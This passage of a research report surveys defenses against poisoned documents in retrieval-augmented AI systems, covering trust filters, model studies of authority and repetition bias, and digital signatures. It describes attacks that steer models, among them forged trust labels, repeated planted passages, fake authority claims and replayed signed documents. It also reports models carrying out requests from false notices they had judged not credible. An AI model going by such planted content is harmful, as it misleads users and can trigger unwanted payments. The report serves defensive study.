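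They use trust to adjust a filter that blocks a passage when its estimated chance of being planted is too high:

block if chance ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + ρκ)

Here ρ is how many times worse it is to admit a planted passage than to block a genuine one, and κ is the source's multiplier, which is 1 for a new source, can fall to 0.25 for a trusted one and can rise to 20 for a distrusted one. If ρ is 10, the system blocks a new source's passage when the chance that it was planted reaches 9%. The threshold is 29% for a fully trusted source and 0.5% for a fully distrusted one. Because the multiplier cannot fall below 0.25, even a fully trusted source is still checked. But an attacker whose identity has become distrusted can return to a multiplier of 1 by adopting a new identity.

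The three ways of using a trust score treat an unknown source differently:

| Method | What happens to an unknown source | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hard filter | The cutoff excludes it or admits it completely | Losing good new sources, or treating a bad one like any other |
| Reweighting | It appears only if more trusted sources leave room | Planted text gets in on obscure subjects |
| Trust-aware prompting | It reaches the model with a label | The model has to decide how much to believe it |

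A hard filter is the most predictable option, and it suits questions with few legitimate sources, such as one about a supplier's bank account. However, it must either admit or exclude each unknown source. When a version of Li and Chen's system dropped only documents with bad ratings and admitted the rest, 38% of its top five documents were still planted.

Reweighting is the better choice for broad research because it adapts to whichever documents are available. On obscure subjects, however, it can rank untrustworthy documents highly when there are no better ones. A minimum trust score partly solves this problem but leaves some questions unanswered.

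Prompting doesn't remove any documents, so it works best as an addition to the other two methods. Li and Chen's prompt labels documents with a score of 0.7 or more as high trust and those with 0.3 or less as low trust. It instructs the model to strongly prefer the first group and to ignore or discount the second. Documents in between are labeled "medium", and the prompt has no instruction for them. Unknown sources will mostly fall into this group.

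## Do language models weigh sources well on their own?

Ranking weights like those of Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon take effect before the model reads any documents. A source label in the prompt helps only if the model uses it, for example by giving a health agency more weight than an anonymous account. Models already treat sources differently without being asked, but they respond to names and phrasing that an attacker can copy.

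### Government, newspaper, stranger

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured how much a source's name alone changes a model's answer. They used 373 fictional people, buildings, organizations and other entities so that no model could answer from memory. They changed one detail at a time, such as a birth date or the location of a headquarters, to make 7,440 pairs of equally plausible descriptions that conflict on one point.

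They invented the sources too. The newspapers have names like "Melvidra News Press", the government agencies belong to fictional towns, the social media accounts are random words with four digits, and the individuals have common American names. Each test had two steps:

1. The model saw both descriptions as plain tables without sources and chose between two answers, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability that it gave to each.
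2. The model saw the same tables with a source named above each one, and the researchers recorded the probabilities again.

preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

If a model gives option A a 50% probability without sources, and 62% when a government agency backs A and a social media account backs B, its preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Every pair appeared in both orders because many models favor an option for its position. The plain tables kept differences in writing style from affecting the result.

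The team tested 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All 13 favored a description with a source over one marked as having none. Overall, the models favored government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts, and eleven models favored both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. Most models rarely chose the option to say they couldn't answer, although nothing in the prompt settled the conflict.

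This order is a sensible default against anonymous posts. But none of those newspapers existed, so the models were giving weight to names that only sounded like newspapers, and anyone can register a domain with such a name. The circulation figures and follower counts were also just numbers in the prompt.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to predict which ones it will favor in its answers. Schuster and colleagues asked all 13 models directly about 15 pairs of source types, giving 195 cases. In 139 cases, the model stated the same preference it had shown in its answers, but more strongly. In 38, it stated the opposite preference.

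### Saying it twice

The order reversed when the weaker source's claim appeared more than once. The team set one government agency against social media accounts in three ways:

| What the model saw from social media | Average change in preference | Which side the models favored |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points | social media |
| The same two accounts, named above a single table | 6.2 points | government |
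| One account, with its table printed twice | 30.0 points | social media |

A second copy of the text counted for a lot, even though a second account counted for little by itself. That is the wrong way round, because a copy adds no evidence, unlike another independent witness. People make a similar mistake when they see a statement repeatedly. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, a 2026 study of simulated social media users, traces this finding to a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues, in which students rated 60 statements over three sessions, with some of the statements repeated. The usual explanation is that people find a familiar sentence easier to process and take that ease as a sign of truth.

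A retrieval system can produce the same effect by accident when it cuts a page into overlapping passages or finds one press release on three sites, because the prompt then contains the claim several times. An attacker can repeat a claim on purpose, as in PoisonedRAG, which plants five passages per question.

Schuster and colleagues point out that removing duplicates would have solved the problem in this experiment, because the copies were identical. But on the web an attacker can reword each copy. A filter that merges similar texts without checking their sources would also discard agreement between independent publishers.

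Telling the models to assess credibility and to ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original order. The team therefore trained one of its smallest models, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition:

1. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, reads a conflict without repetition, and its answer probabilities become the target.
2. A trainable copy, the student, reads the same conflict and also a version in which one table appears twice.
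3. Training penalizes the student for departing from the teacher's probabilities. The repeated version gets 80% of the weight and the original 20%.

The training used 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and individuals. The test used different entities, and government agencies and social media accounts, which the student hadn't met in training. The figures combine the training with a prompt to consider credibility, averaged over seven runs:

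| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government and no source | 45.9 → 9.6 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Government and social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

Training removed almost four fifths of the repetition effect in both cases, and the model kept 72.5% of its preference for a government source over none. Before training, the repetition effect in the second row was about ten times as strong as the competing preference.

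The method keeps whatever preferences the teacher had, good or bad, so it doesn't teach a model which sources to trust. Schuster and colleagues also tested only multiple-choice questions in English, without step-by-step reasoning, and say they don't know whether the training carries over to realistic settings.

### Real experts and fake ones

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested how far a model will follow an authority against what it already knows. They gave eight models trivia questions and added a one-line note that credited a wrong answer to an unnamed "verified source" and gave no reason. In seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, the note flipped between 45% and 88% of the answers that the model had got right without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the exception, gave no more wrong answers with the note than without it.

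In all five open-weight models, wording the wrong answer as a hedged suggestion caused the fewest flips, and saying it had been verified caused the most. The same wrong answer from a user who claimed to be an expert had a smaller effect in most models.

Deferring to authority isn't a defect in itself, as an experiment with both right and wrong endorsements shows. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 open-weight models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, with a line saying which answer a certain person favored. The person had one of four levels of expertise. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical questions, of which it answered 54.3% correctly without help:

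| Who endorses the answer | Endorsement is right | Endorsement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

If the physician is right with probability p, the average gain is 38.1p − 35.6(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 48%. Real physicians are right well over 48% of the time, so the model benefits from deferring to them. It also defers less to weak sources, so a wrong answer from a first-year student lowered its score by only 1.9 points. Accurately labeling an anonymous post would limit the damage in the same way.

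When an attacker who is always wrong falsely signs as a physician, the model's loss of accuracy rises from 1.9 points to 35.6. Mammen and colleagues also found that the model becomes more certain of the wrong answer, as measured by how its probabilities spread over the options.

Suppose that real physicians are right 90% of the time and that forgers always back a wrong answer. Deferring to apparent physicians then still helps on average until about 46% of them are fake. But an attacker doesn't spread forgeries evenly over all questions, and every endorsement the model reads on the targeted question may be forged.

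### Recognizing the better source and using it

Most of the models in those experiments are small or a generation old. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) included newer ones and tested separately whether a model can tell which source is more reliable and whether it uses that information. In the basic test, two observers give conflicting reports, and the prompt states how often each observer's earlier reports proved right. The researchers asked the model which observer had the better record and, in a separate request, which report it would go with. They then swapped the two records and measured how much the choice changed, from 0 points (not at all) to 100 (always).

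They also varied whether reports came from separate observations or from the same one.

| Model | Identifies the better record | Change when records swap | Change with independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

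All six models could tell which observer was more reliable, but they ranged from always following that observer to ignoring reliability altogether. There is no correct answer, since nothing in the prompt resolves the conflict, but both extremes are worrying in a retrieval system. Qwen3.8-27B would ignore an accurate trust label. GPT-6 Sol would always follow the source with the better record, so fake sites with perfect records could steer it. Whether reports were independent also barely affected its choices.

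An explicit rule for weighing evidence can change this. The researchers gave two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters a ledger of the evidence, then added a principle for weighing it. The principle made the models' choices 39.2 and 47.2 points more responsive to the observers' records than the ledger alone did. A model with 9 billion parameters didn't respond in the same way. An operator who puts trust labels in a prompt should therefore also state how to use them, and then check that their model does so.

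In *Beyond Belief* (2026), models with access to tools carried out requests in false notices that they had judged not credible. A label may well lower a model's stated trust in an email without stopping the model from making the payment the email requests, which is a reason to have something other than the model check its actions.

### The price of a stubborn model

Training models to resist outside claims can make them reject useful corrections, as *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) shows. The paper compares how often four models changed an answer when a user suggested a different one with how often they did so when the suggestion came from a credible source, such as a textbook or an expert. Half of the suggestions were correct and would have improved the answer.

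Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27% of the credible source's suggestions, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, so it rejected many corrections it should have accepted. Prompts against flattering the user similarly made models less responsive to both users and sources.

This matters more in a RAG system than in a chat, because the retrieved documents are meant to correct the model when its knowledge is out of date. A model that rejects a planted document by relying on what it learned in training will also reject a genuine notice that a drug's dosage has changed.

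Researchers disagree somewhat about whether deference to users and deference to sources are one problem. Shapira and colleagues switched off 1,000 of the weights behind agreement with users in two small models, and the models also became less responsive to reliable sources. When they ran a separate search for the weights behind source deference, about a third were the same. Kumar and Chopra emphasize the differences. In three models, suppressing the internal signal linked to source endorsements cut compliance with false sources by 64 to 78 points, while suppressing the signal linked to users cut it by at most 11.

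The two results are consistent if the behaviors overlap only partly. Either way, a model that scores well on resisting users may still follow a planted page. Kumar and Chopra's method could reduce that weakness, but only in models whose internals the operator can change. On trivia, it cut compliance with the false note from 42.7% to 5.2% in Qwen3.5, by 16 to 30 percentage points in three other models, and hardly at all in Gemma-4. They didn't test whether the altered models still accept true information from sources.

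### What makes a page convincing

A model with no source label has to judge a page by its text. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, studied which features of a text persuade models. Six models read a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates of a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the rest, and the researchers varied how it presented its claim. They scored its influence from 0, where the model's estimate matched the other sources, to 1, where it matched that source's estimate.

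A bare claim had almost no pull on the models. A plausible description of a method had a lot, and statistics added more, even when they were impossible. In one version, the source reported a margin of error about 50 times too narrow for its sample size. This source had a pull of 0.67 on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 0.68 for one with valid statistics. Across all six models, impossible statistics added about 74% as much pull as valid ones.

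The models could often detect the problem. Opus 4.5 detected the impossible margin every time when it reviewed the claim alone. In the discussion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the margin was suspicious but still gave the source significant weight. It estimated the figure at 52% to 55%, while the other sources averaged about 82%.

Prompting models to check the numbers mostly made them discount statistics in general. Even a checklist naming the exact errors to look for reduced the influence of valid statistics as well as impossible ones. Opus 4.5 came closest to telling the two apart, with influence falling by 0.39 for impossible statistics and 0.18 for valid ones. An operator wouldn't have such a checklist in practice, because writing it requires knowing the errors in advance.

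Technical jargon from the wrong field persuaded the models little more than a bare claim did. This is mildly reassuring, because it means the models do require the right kind of method. But any current language model can write a suitable methods paragraph in seconds.

A source's credibility also depends on the subject. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), models rated obscure, profound-sounding statements credited to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. The spiritual leader scored higher in ten of twelve combinations of model and format. When the researchers rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the spiritual leader's rating fell and the scientist's hardly changed. A fixed ranking of source types, with government at the top, is therefore only an average over subjects. Schuster and colleagues give a human example from a 1951 study in which Americans believed the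 physicist Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines, although he was an individual and *Pravda* was a newspaper.

### Models as raters of real sites

Since models have read so much about well-known publishers, an operator might ask a model to rate sites and skip the hand-made lists. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *AuthorityBench*, tried this with five open-weight models and 10,000 web domains, using PageRank as the measure of authority. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters. The table shows how well the models' order matched PageRank's when they scored a list of ten domains, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

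| Model | Domain name only | Domain name and page text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.66 | 0.27 |

Seeing the page made the ratings worse in most set-ups, and much worse for the smaller models. Yao and colleagues conclude that authority is distinct from style or fluency. That fits Pradhan and Goley's results, in which the text of a claim misled models about its quality.

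The models also rated names ending in .gov higher, which is reasonable. Using their ratings to choose documents improved answers to 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine. However, PageRank measures prominence, and Dong and colleagues found it almost unrelated to factual accuracy.

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, a 2025 study, compared models' ratings of news outlets with expert ratings. Measured against NewsGuard's, the models tended to misclassify right-leaning outlets as unreliable and to classify center and left-leaning outlets as reliable. GPT-4o mini misclassified 33% of the outlets NewsGuard rates as reliable. These are older models, and NewsGuard has its critics, but a source list drafted by a model could bias a system's answers on politics without anyone intending it.

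Little-known sites are even harder for models to rate. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, a 2026 paper on rating news domains, gives examples from a Llama model, with Media Bias/Fact Check as the reference. The model rated witneygazette.com as medium because the name suggested a local news site with a narrow scope, while the reference rating was high. It rated gooddaytemple.com as low because it couldn't find any information about the site. The reference rating was also low, but the same reasoning would have given an honest new site a low rating too.

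Language models' ratings of sources are most reliable for sites that an operator could have rated without help. For an unknown domain, the model has little to judge by except the domain name and the page's content, and an attacker can choose both.

### Who writes the label

*GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) includes a small test of credibility labels. The researchers used planted text to attack GraphRAG, which builds a graph from the documents, as LightRAG does. Through most of the paper, they count an attack as successful if the system gives any wrong answer. They then added a sentence to every passage rating its trustworthiness, 5 out of 5 for genuine passages and 3 out of 5 for questionable ones. On one dataset, the attack's success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%.

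That is a large effect for one mild sentence. Because the label was part of the text, the model that built the graph could have carried it into the graph descriptions, where the source information went missing in He's tests. But the researchers labeled the passages knowing which ones were planted, and nearly half of the attacks still worked. They call this labeling a simplified version of a design in which the retriever would also use the scores for ranking.

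The test also shows that the defense should not put its ratings inside the passage, because whoever writes the passage can add a rating of 5 out of 5. The model would then have two conflicting ratings and could not reliably tell which came from the system.

Models are poor at noticing that difference. Shapira and colleagues compared a wrong answer that a lookup tool returned with a user's mere report that the tool had returned it, and the report moved most models nearly as much. Kumar and Chopra's source endorsements also worked from inside a block of retrieved text. The software therefore has to keep the two apart:

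1. It takes the label from the record that it made when the document arrived, and ignores anything the document states about its own origin.
2. It puts the label outside the passage, in the same place every time.
3. It removes text inside the passage that imitates the label's format.
4. It tells the model, in the operator's instructions, to treat claims of authority within a passage as part of the content.

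Step 3 catches only imitations of the label. A page may also state in ordinary prose that a ministry or university has confirmed its claim, and no filter can delete every such sentence without also deleting honest citations. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) treats faked trust signals as a separate category of attack on web search agents.

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question that claimed that authorities supported a false answer. Between 61% and 91% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the dataset and the model. An attack counted as successful if another model judged that the answer had adopted the false claim.

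The figures should be discounted somewhat. For two of the three datasets, the corpus held only 100 to 200 genuine passages, so retrieval was easy. The four models attacked each had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The strongest rival attack matched this one or came within 11 points of it, so the claimed backing may account for only part of the success.

Software could check some of these claims. If a blog post cites a ministry's guidance, the system can search the ministry's domain for it and add "cited source found" or "cited source not found" to the label. A "not found" result doesn't prove a forgery, since the guidance may be on paper or behind a login, but it stops the ministry's name from counting in the post's favor.

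Another approach is to train models to use labels. Yao and colleagues describe early work from 2024 in which Pan and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents with explicit credibility labels. Deng and colleagues later proposed using scores assigned in advance to reduce the influence of less reliable sources, and RA-RAG, by Hwang and colleagues, estimates such scores from how much sources agree. Schuster and colleagues' repetition training continues this work with a narrower goal.

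Training a model to follow source labels makes it more important that the labels and the records behind them are accurate, because the model will also follow forged labels more reliably.

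## What does a digital signature on a document prove?

A label that names a health ministry as a document's source is only as reliable as the evidence that the ministry issued the document. For most documents, that evidence is the address from which the system fetched the file or the account that uploaded it, and a copy of the file includes neither. A digital signature can still serve as evidence when it is copied with the document, because anyone can check it against the text.

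### From text to signature

A signer has two keys. The private key makes signatures and stays secret, and the public key lets anyone check them. Signing a document for a corpus takes four steps, and checking it takes a fifth:

1. The publisher puts the text in a fixed form, with one character encoding, one kind of line ending and agreed rules for spaces.
2. It computes a hash of that text, the same kind of fingerprint that a list of approved files uses.
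3. It signs the hash with the private key and attaches the signature or publishes it in a separate file.
4. It publishes the public key in a place that readers can connect with the publisher.
5. When a copy arrives, the retrieval system repeats steps 1 and 2, then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the resulting hash.

Step 1 causes most of the practical problems. Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The two look identical on screen but have different hashes, so without a fixed form, a harmless conversion between them would break the signature. A form that ignores too much is also dangerous. If it drops all spaces, "take 1 50 mg tablet" and "take 150 mg tablet" have the same hash, so a signature on one is also valid for the other.

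Web pages are especially hard to sign. Their code often changes with every visit because of advertisements and session data, and two programs that extract the readable text may produce different characters. The publisher therefore has to sign a separate, clean text version of the page.

A valid signature shows that someone with this private key signed exactly this text in its fixed form. It doesn't show that the signer wrote the text, or that the text is true, current or harmless. If a company's document system automatically signed every file it stored, it would also have signed the false sales report in the ConfusedPilot example. A forum that signed its pages would also sign any comments planted on them. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Microsoft's Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that valid provenance data doesn't prove that the content of an image or video is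 true, and that trust depends on how far the reader trusts the signer.

### Checking one passage of a signed document

A signature covers the whole document, but a RAG system cuts the document into passages. The hash of one passage doesn't match the hash the publisher signed, so the system can't check the passage without fetching the rest of the document. Signing each passage separately would work, but it requires more signatures and doesn't show that the passages belong to the same document.

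A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, solves this with a single signature. Suppose a document has eight passages. The publisher hashes each one to get h1 to h8, then hashes them in pairs, so that h12 comes from h1 and h2. It hashes the four results in pairs, then the last two, and signs the final hash, called the root. To check passage 3, a system needs the passage, the signed root and three other hashes (h4, h12 and h5678):

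h3 = hash(passage 3)

h34 = hash(h3, h4)

h1234 = hash(h12, h34)

root = hash(h1234, h5678)

If the result equals the signed root, passage 3 belongs to the document. Changing one character of the passage would change h3 and every hash above it. Three hashes are enough because 2³ = 8, and each doubling of the document adds one more hash. For a corpus of a million passages, the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with the common SHA-256 method.

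The proof doesn't cover the content of neighboring passages. If passage 3 gives a drug dose and passage 4 gives the exception for children, a system that retrieves only passage 3 will have a valid proof for a misleading extract. The system also has to split the text exactly where the publisher did. Publishers can't know how every system splits documents, so it is more practical for the operator to check the publisher's signature on the whole document when it arrives, split the document, and sign a tree of its own passages. The operator's signature then shows only that the passages came from a document that passed the check.

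Vectors and derived text need their own protection. An intruder who can edit the index could change a passage's vector so that the passage is retrieved for the wrong questions, without altering its text. Summaries and graph descriptions have no publisher's signature, and in He's tests graph descriptions carried planted claims past the manifest. The operator can sign derived text together with the hashes of its sources, which records where the text came from but not whether the model summarized it correctly.

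### Keys, names and old versions

Anyone can create a key pair and call it "Ministry of Health", so a system needs evidence that a key belongs to the named owner. A company can list its employees' keys in the staff directory. On the web, a certificate authority, an organization that checks applicants' identities, can sign a statement linking a key to a name. A publisher can also post its key on its own domain, but if the domain lapses, whoever takes it over can post a new key there.

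A thief who copies a private key can make mathematically valid signatures. When the owner discovers the theft, they revoke the key by announcing that nobody should accept it any longer. Suppose the theft happened on March 1 and the owner revoked the key on June 1. Documents signed in February are still good, but the signature alone can't identify them, because the thief can write any date into a document before signing it. An independent timestamp service can show that a document existed by a certain time by signing its hash together with the current time. The system can then keep documents stamped before March 1 and reject the rest.

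An attacker can also succeed without the key, by reusing an old signed document. Suppose a shop signs edition 3 of its refund policy, with a limit of €500, and later signs edition 4, with a limit of €100. Someone who wants the higher limit uploads edition 3 again. The text is genuine, the signature is valid and nobody has revoked the key. To stop this, the publisher also needs to sign a list of current editions, with a short expiry date so that an attacker can't replay an old list for long. Some software update systems work this way. The list would help even without an attacker, since LightRAG mixed up official editions in He's tests.

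A revocation is of little use if the system checks signatures only when documents arrive. After a revocation, the system must find everything that came from the compromised source. In *RAGtrap*, Kapelinski and Kreutz propose recording a signed provenance entry for each passage when it enters the corpus, indexed by source and by content hash. The operator can then remove a source's passages without discarding unrelated ones.

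### Email has had this for years

Email is the largest working example of signed text, and it uses three checks. SPF lets a domain list the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs the headers and a hash of the message, and the domain publishes the public key in DNS, the directory that also translates domain names into network addresses. DMARC requires the domain that passes one of those checks to match the visible "From" address. It also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to set up all three.

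These checks make it much harder to send mail in another domain's name, but dishonest senders can set up all three on their own domains. The email in an attack like EchoLeak could pass every check, because the attacker doesn't need to pose as anyone. For Dana, who pays suppliers, a pass on the supplier's exact domain rules out a stranger who only forges the address, but not a look-alike domain or an intruder in the supplier's mailbox.

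In April 2025, the software developer Nick Johnson described a phishing email that carried a valid DKIM signature from Google, although attackers had written the message in it. They had registered an application with Google and put the message in the application's name. Google then sent them an automatic security alert that quoted the name, and they forwarded the alert to their victims with the signature intact.

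Two other problems with DKIM are relevant to document corpora. A signer can sign only the first part of a message, which lets someone else add text without breaking the signature. Mailing lists also often break signatures by adding a footer, so receivers can't treat every failed check as a forgery. A pipeline that converts and cleans documents before checking their signatures will produce the same kind of false alarm.

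### Content credentials and their critics

The best-known signing system for published media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Its content credentials are signed records attached to a file that can describe what made the file, when and where, and any edits. Hashes connect the record to the file's contents.

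Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, find only two security claims in the C2PA specifications. One is that validators, the programs that check credentials, can detect tampering with the record. The other is that they can detect changes to the file, except in parts that the signer has excluded from protection. The team, which includes a researcher at the US National Security Agency, examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 and concluded that the system achieves neither. They tested images, but most of the weaknesses would matter for a signed report in a corpus too:

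| Weakness | What the team found | What it could mean for a signed document |
|---|---|---|
| Validators may skip revocation checks | Nikon revoked a certificate after someone used a camera to sign an AI image. Months later, one validator still reported the signature as valid. | A document signed with a stolen key passes |
| Others can replace the timestamp | Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so a new one goes unnoticed | The system can't tell documents signed before a theft from later ones |
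| Some parts of a file are unprotected | The team changed the GPS location in a photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location | An outsider changes details that the system indexes as metadata |
| Certificates expire | An image from an Arizona government pilot passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed | Genuine archived documents start to fail |

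Validators also gave contradictory results for the same file. The coalition's certification program relies largely on companies' own reports and doesn't examine their source code.

Some of these weaknesses come from deliberate choices. C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, since asking a certificate's issuer whether it has been revoked can reveal what someone is looking at. It allows parts of a file to go unprotected so that photographers can remove their location later. Golaszewski and colleagues answer that validators could download a whole list of revoked certificates, which reveals less, and that an additional signature could cover the removal of a location. They note that version 2.3 of the specifications and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

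Young and colleagues' report offers a partial defense, although it came out in January 2026, three months before the critique. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, but Young and colleagues concede that an ordinary offline camera can't produce high-confidence provenance without secure hardware. They point to version 2.3 of the standard, under which signing certificates reflect how secure the device or program is. They also recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results by default, and that validation sites update their lists of trusted signers after incidents. I think this answers the critics' objection about weak devices but only partly answers the one about revocation, because an up-to-date list of signers helps only if the validator uses it.

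A record can also mislead when every check works. For *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with an AI model and added an invisible watermark marking them as synthetic. They then signed the images with a credential that described an ordinary edit in a photo program. The credential omitted the disclosure of AI generation, an optional field in the specification, and the signature was valid. They made the signing certificate themselves, so a validator that accepts only known signers should flag it, but a careless or dishonest known signer could omit the same field.

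They solved this by checking the credential and the watermark together, which classified all 3,500 test images correctly. Text has no equally good second signal. Young and colleagues report that paraphrasing defeats every text watermarking method and that these methods work poorly on short passages.

C2PA applies to little of what a RAG system reads. According to Young and colleagues, it covered text only in formats with room for metadata, such as Office documents and PDF files. Plain text has no obvious place for the record, and copying a paragraph out of a PDF leaves the record behind. Most ingestion pipelines also lose the record when they extract text, so they would have to validate the file first. Users can easily strip credentials too. For media, Young and colleagues suggest a watermark containing an identifier that leads back to the lost record, but this depends on the watermark being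 durable.

An operator has more control over validation than a member of the public, who opens an image in whichever validator is available and gets that validator's rules. The operator can choose one validator for the whole corpus, require revocation checks and accept only a short list of signers.

### Proposals for retrieval

The survey by Xu and colleagues lists two defenses that use provenance to protect the knowledge base, D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers. The two use signatures for different purposes.

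In D-RAG, experts sign their votes. Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, in *D-RAG*, divide the corpus into subjects, each with its own group of experts and its own blockchain, a shared log that members can add to but can't quietly alter. A new document enters in four steps:

1. A member proposes the document with its sources, and proves that they belong to the group without revealing which member they are.
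2. Every member compares the document with its sources and submits an encrypted vote with a signature, so that nobody can vote twice.
3. The group adds up the votes without decrypting any single one.
4. If at least 70% approve, the document enters the database, and the log records its hash and the hash of its sources.

The result is like an editorial board's decision, recorded so that tampering can be detected. In a group of 20, 14 corrupt or careless members can admit a false document, and 7 can block a correct one. Andersen and colleagues list possible attackers, including outsiders, colluding members and insiders who abuse their permissions, but they did not test any attacks. They tested whether GPT-4o would rank a relevant document first for six questions about aerodynamics, and it did so for five or six of them when ranking ten documents. The vote's privacy steps took less than 0.6 seconds,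 while retrieving and ranking documents for one question took two to five minutes because the test ran the participating computers one after another.

Hiding the proposer reduces favoritism in the vote. But if a document later turns out to be false, the operator can't look up what else the same member proposed, a search that RAGtrap makes easy.

Proof-Carrying Answers, which Shukla and Joshi proposed in 2025, is closer to the hash tree described above. According to *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026), it attaches a signature and a tree proof to each retrieved passage. The system includes a claim in its answer only if every passage supporting the claim passes the check. One signer vouches for a snapshot of the whole corpus.

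This design helps against an attacker who changes or inserts text after the signer has taken the snapshot, for example by breaking into the database. It doesn't help if the poisoned document was already in the corpus, because the signer then signs it along with everything else. Because there is only one signer, an attacker also needs to steal only one key. Liu and colleagues praise the design but report no test results for it.

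How much is lost by declining to answer depends on the signatures and on how well the software decides which passages support each claim. The answer check in He's experiments refused most clean questions partly because it did this badly. *ProvenAI* (2026) points out that every retrieved document and every citation can be authentic while passages outside the cited set still shape the answer. The system should therefore check every passage before it enters the prompt, whether or not the answer cites it.

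In Liu and colleagues' design, a committee of experts scores each document when it is registered. Individual scores stay secret, but anyone can verify the total and repeat the ranking that used it. The design also registers a hash of each document's vector to guard against tampering with the index. In a prototype with a committee of four, combining 100 votes took about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it for the group signature that authorizes the total. Without that signature it took 2.4 milliseconds, but the system could no longer detect an unauthorized total. The tests didn't include false documents, and Liu and colleagues note that a document with a high score has the committee's approval but may still be wrong.

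*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) treats poisoning as a software supply chain problem, in which an organization has to verify each component it takes from others. The design, for government services such as tax guidance, borrows from C2PA and blocks unsigned and forged documents before indexing. This rule is reasonable for an agency whose documents come from a few known offices, but it would exclude almost everything on the open web.

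### What an unsigned document should count for

Nobody seems to publish a reliable count of signed web pages, but the share is probably close to zero, because browsers don't look for signatures on articles and common publishing software doesn't make them. The padlock in the address bar shows that the browser has a secure connection to the named site, but it leaves no signature on the page that a third party could check later.

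Signed text is common in only a few places. Software distributors sign their packages, the US Government Publishing Office signs PDF files of federal laws, and the European Union signs the electronic edition of its Official Journal, where it publishes its legislation. An assistant for lawyers could already use the signatures on these legal texts.

How suspicious a missing signature is depends on who supposedly published the document. Suppose that 1% of honest web pages are signed and no planted ones are. A missing signature then raises the odds that a page is planted by only about 1% (a factor of 1 ÷ 0.99), which is too little to be useful. If a publisher signs 99% of its documents, however, a missing signature on a document in its name multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100. A general penalty for unsigned text would therefore mostly penalize honest publishers, but a rule can be strict for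 publishers that sign nearly all their documents.

DMARC already works like this, since each domain's owner announces how receivers should treat mail that fails the checks. A retrieval system could keep a similar list of publishers that sign everything, and reject documents in their names that have no valid signature. For other publishers, it could use other evidence of origin, such as the domain. In both cases, a failed signature should count the same as a missing one, because an attacker could avoid any extra penalty for failure by deleting the signature.

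## What does restricting sources cost in coverage, freshness and balance?

A rule against unsigned documents would exclude almost the whole open web. Domain lists and trust scores exclude far less, but they still remove legitimate pages along with planted ones. This loss is easy to overlook, because a report that omits a useful fact can read as smoothly as one that includes it.

### Blocking eight platforms

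Zhang and colleagues measured the loss from the simplest defense they tested, which was to block the eight user-generated platforms they had counted, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. They ran Co-STORM on all 176 questions with and without the block. An open model trained to grade text scored each report from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The team also scored how much each report's sources differed in meaning.

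| Average per report | No block | Eight platforms blocked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 | −18% |
| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 | −13% |
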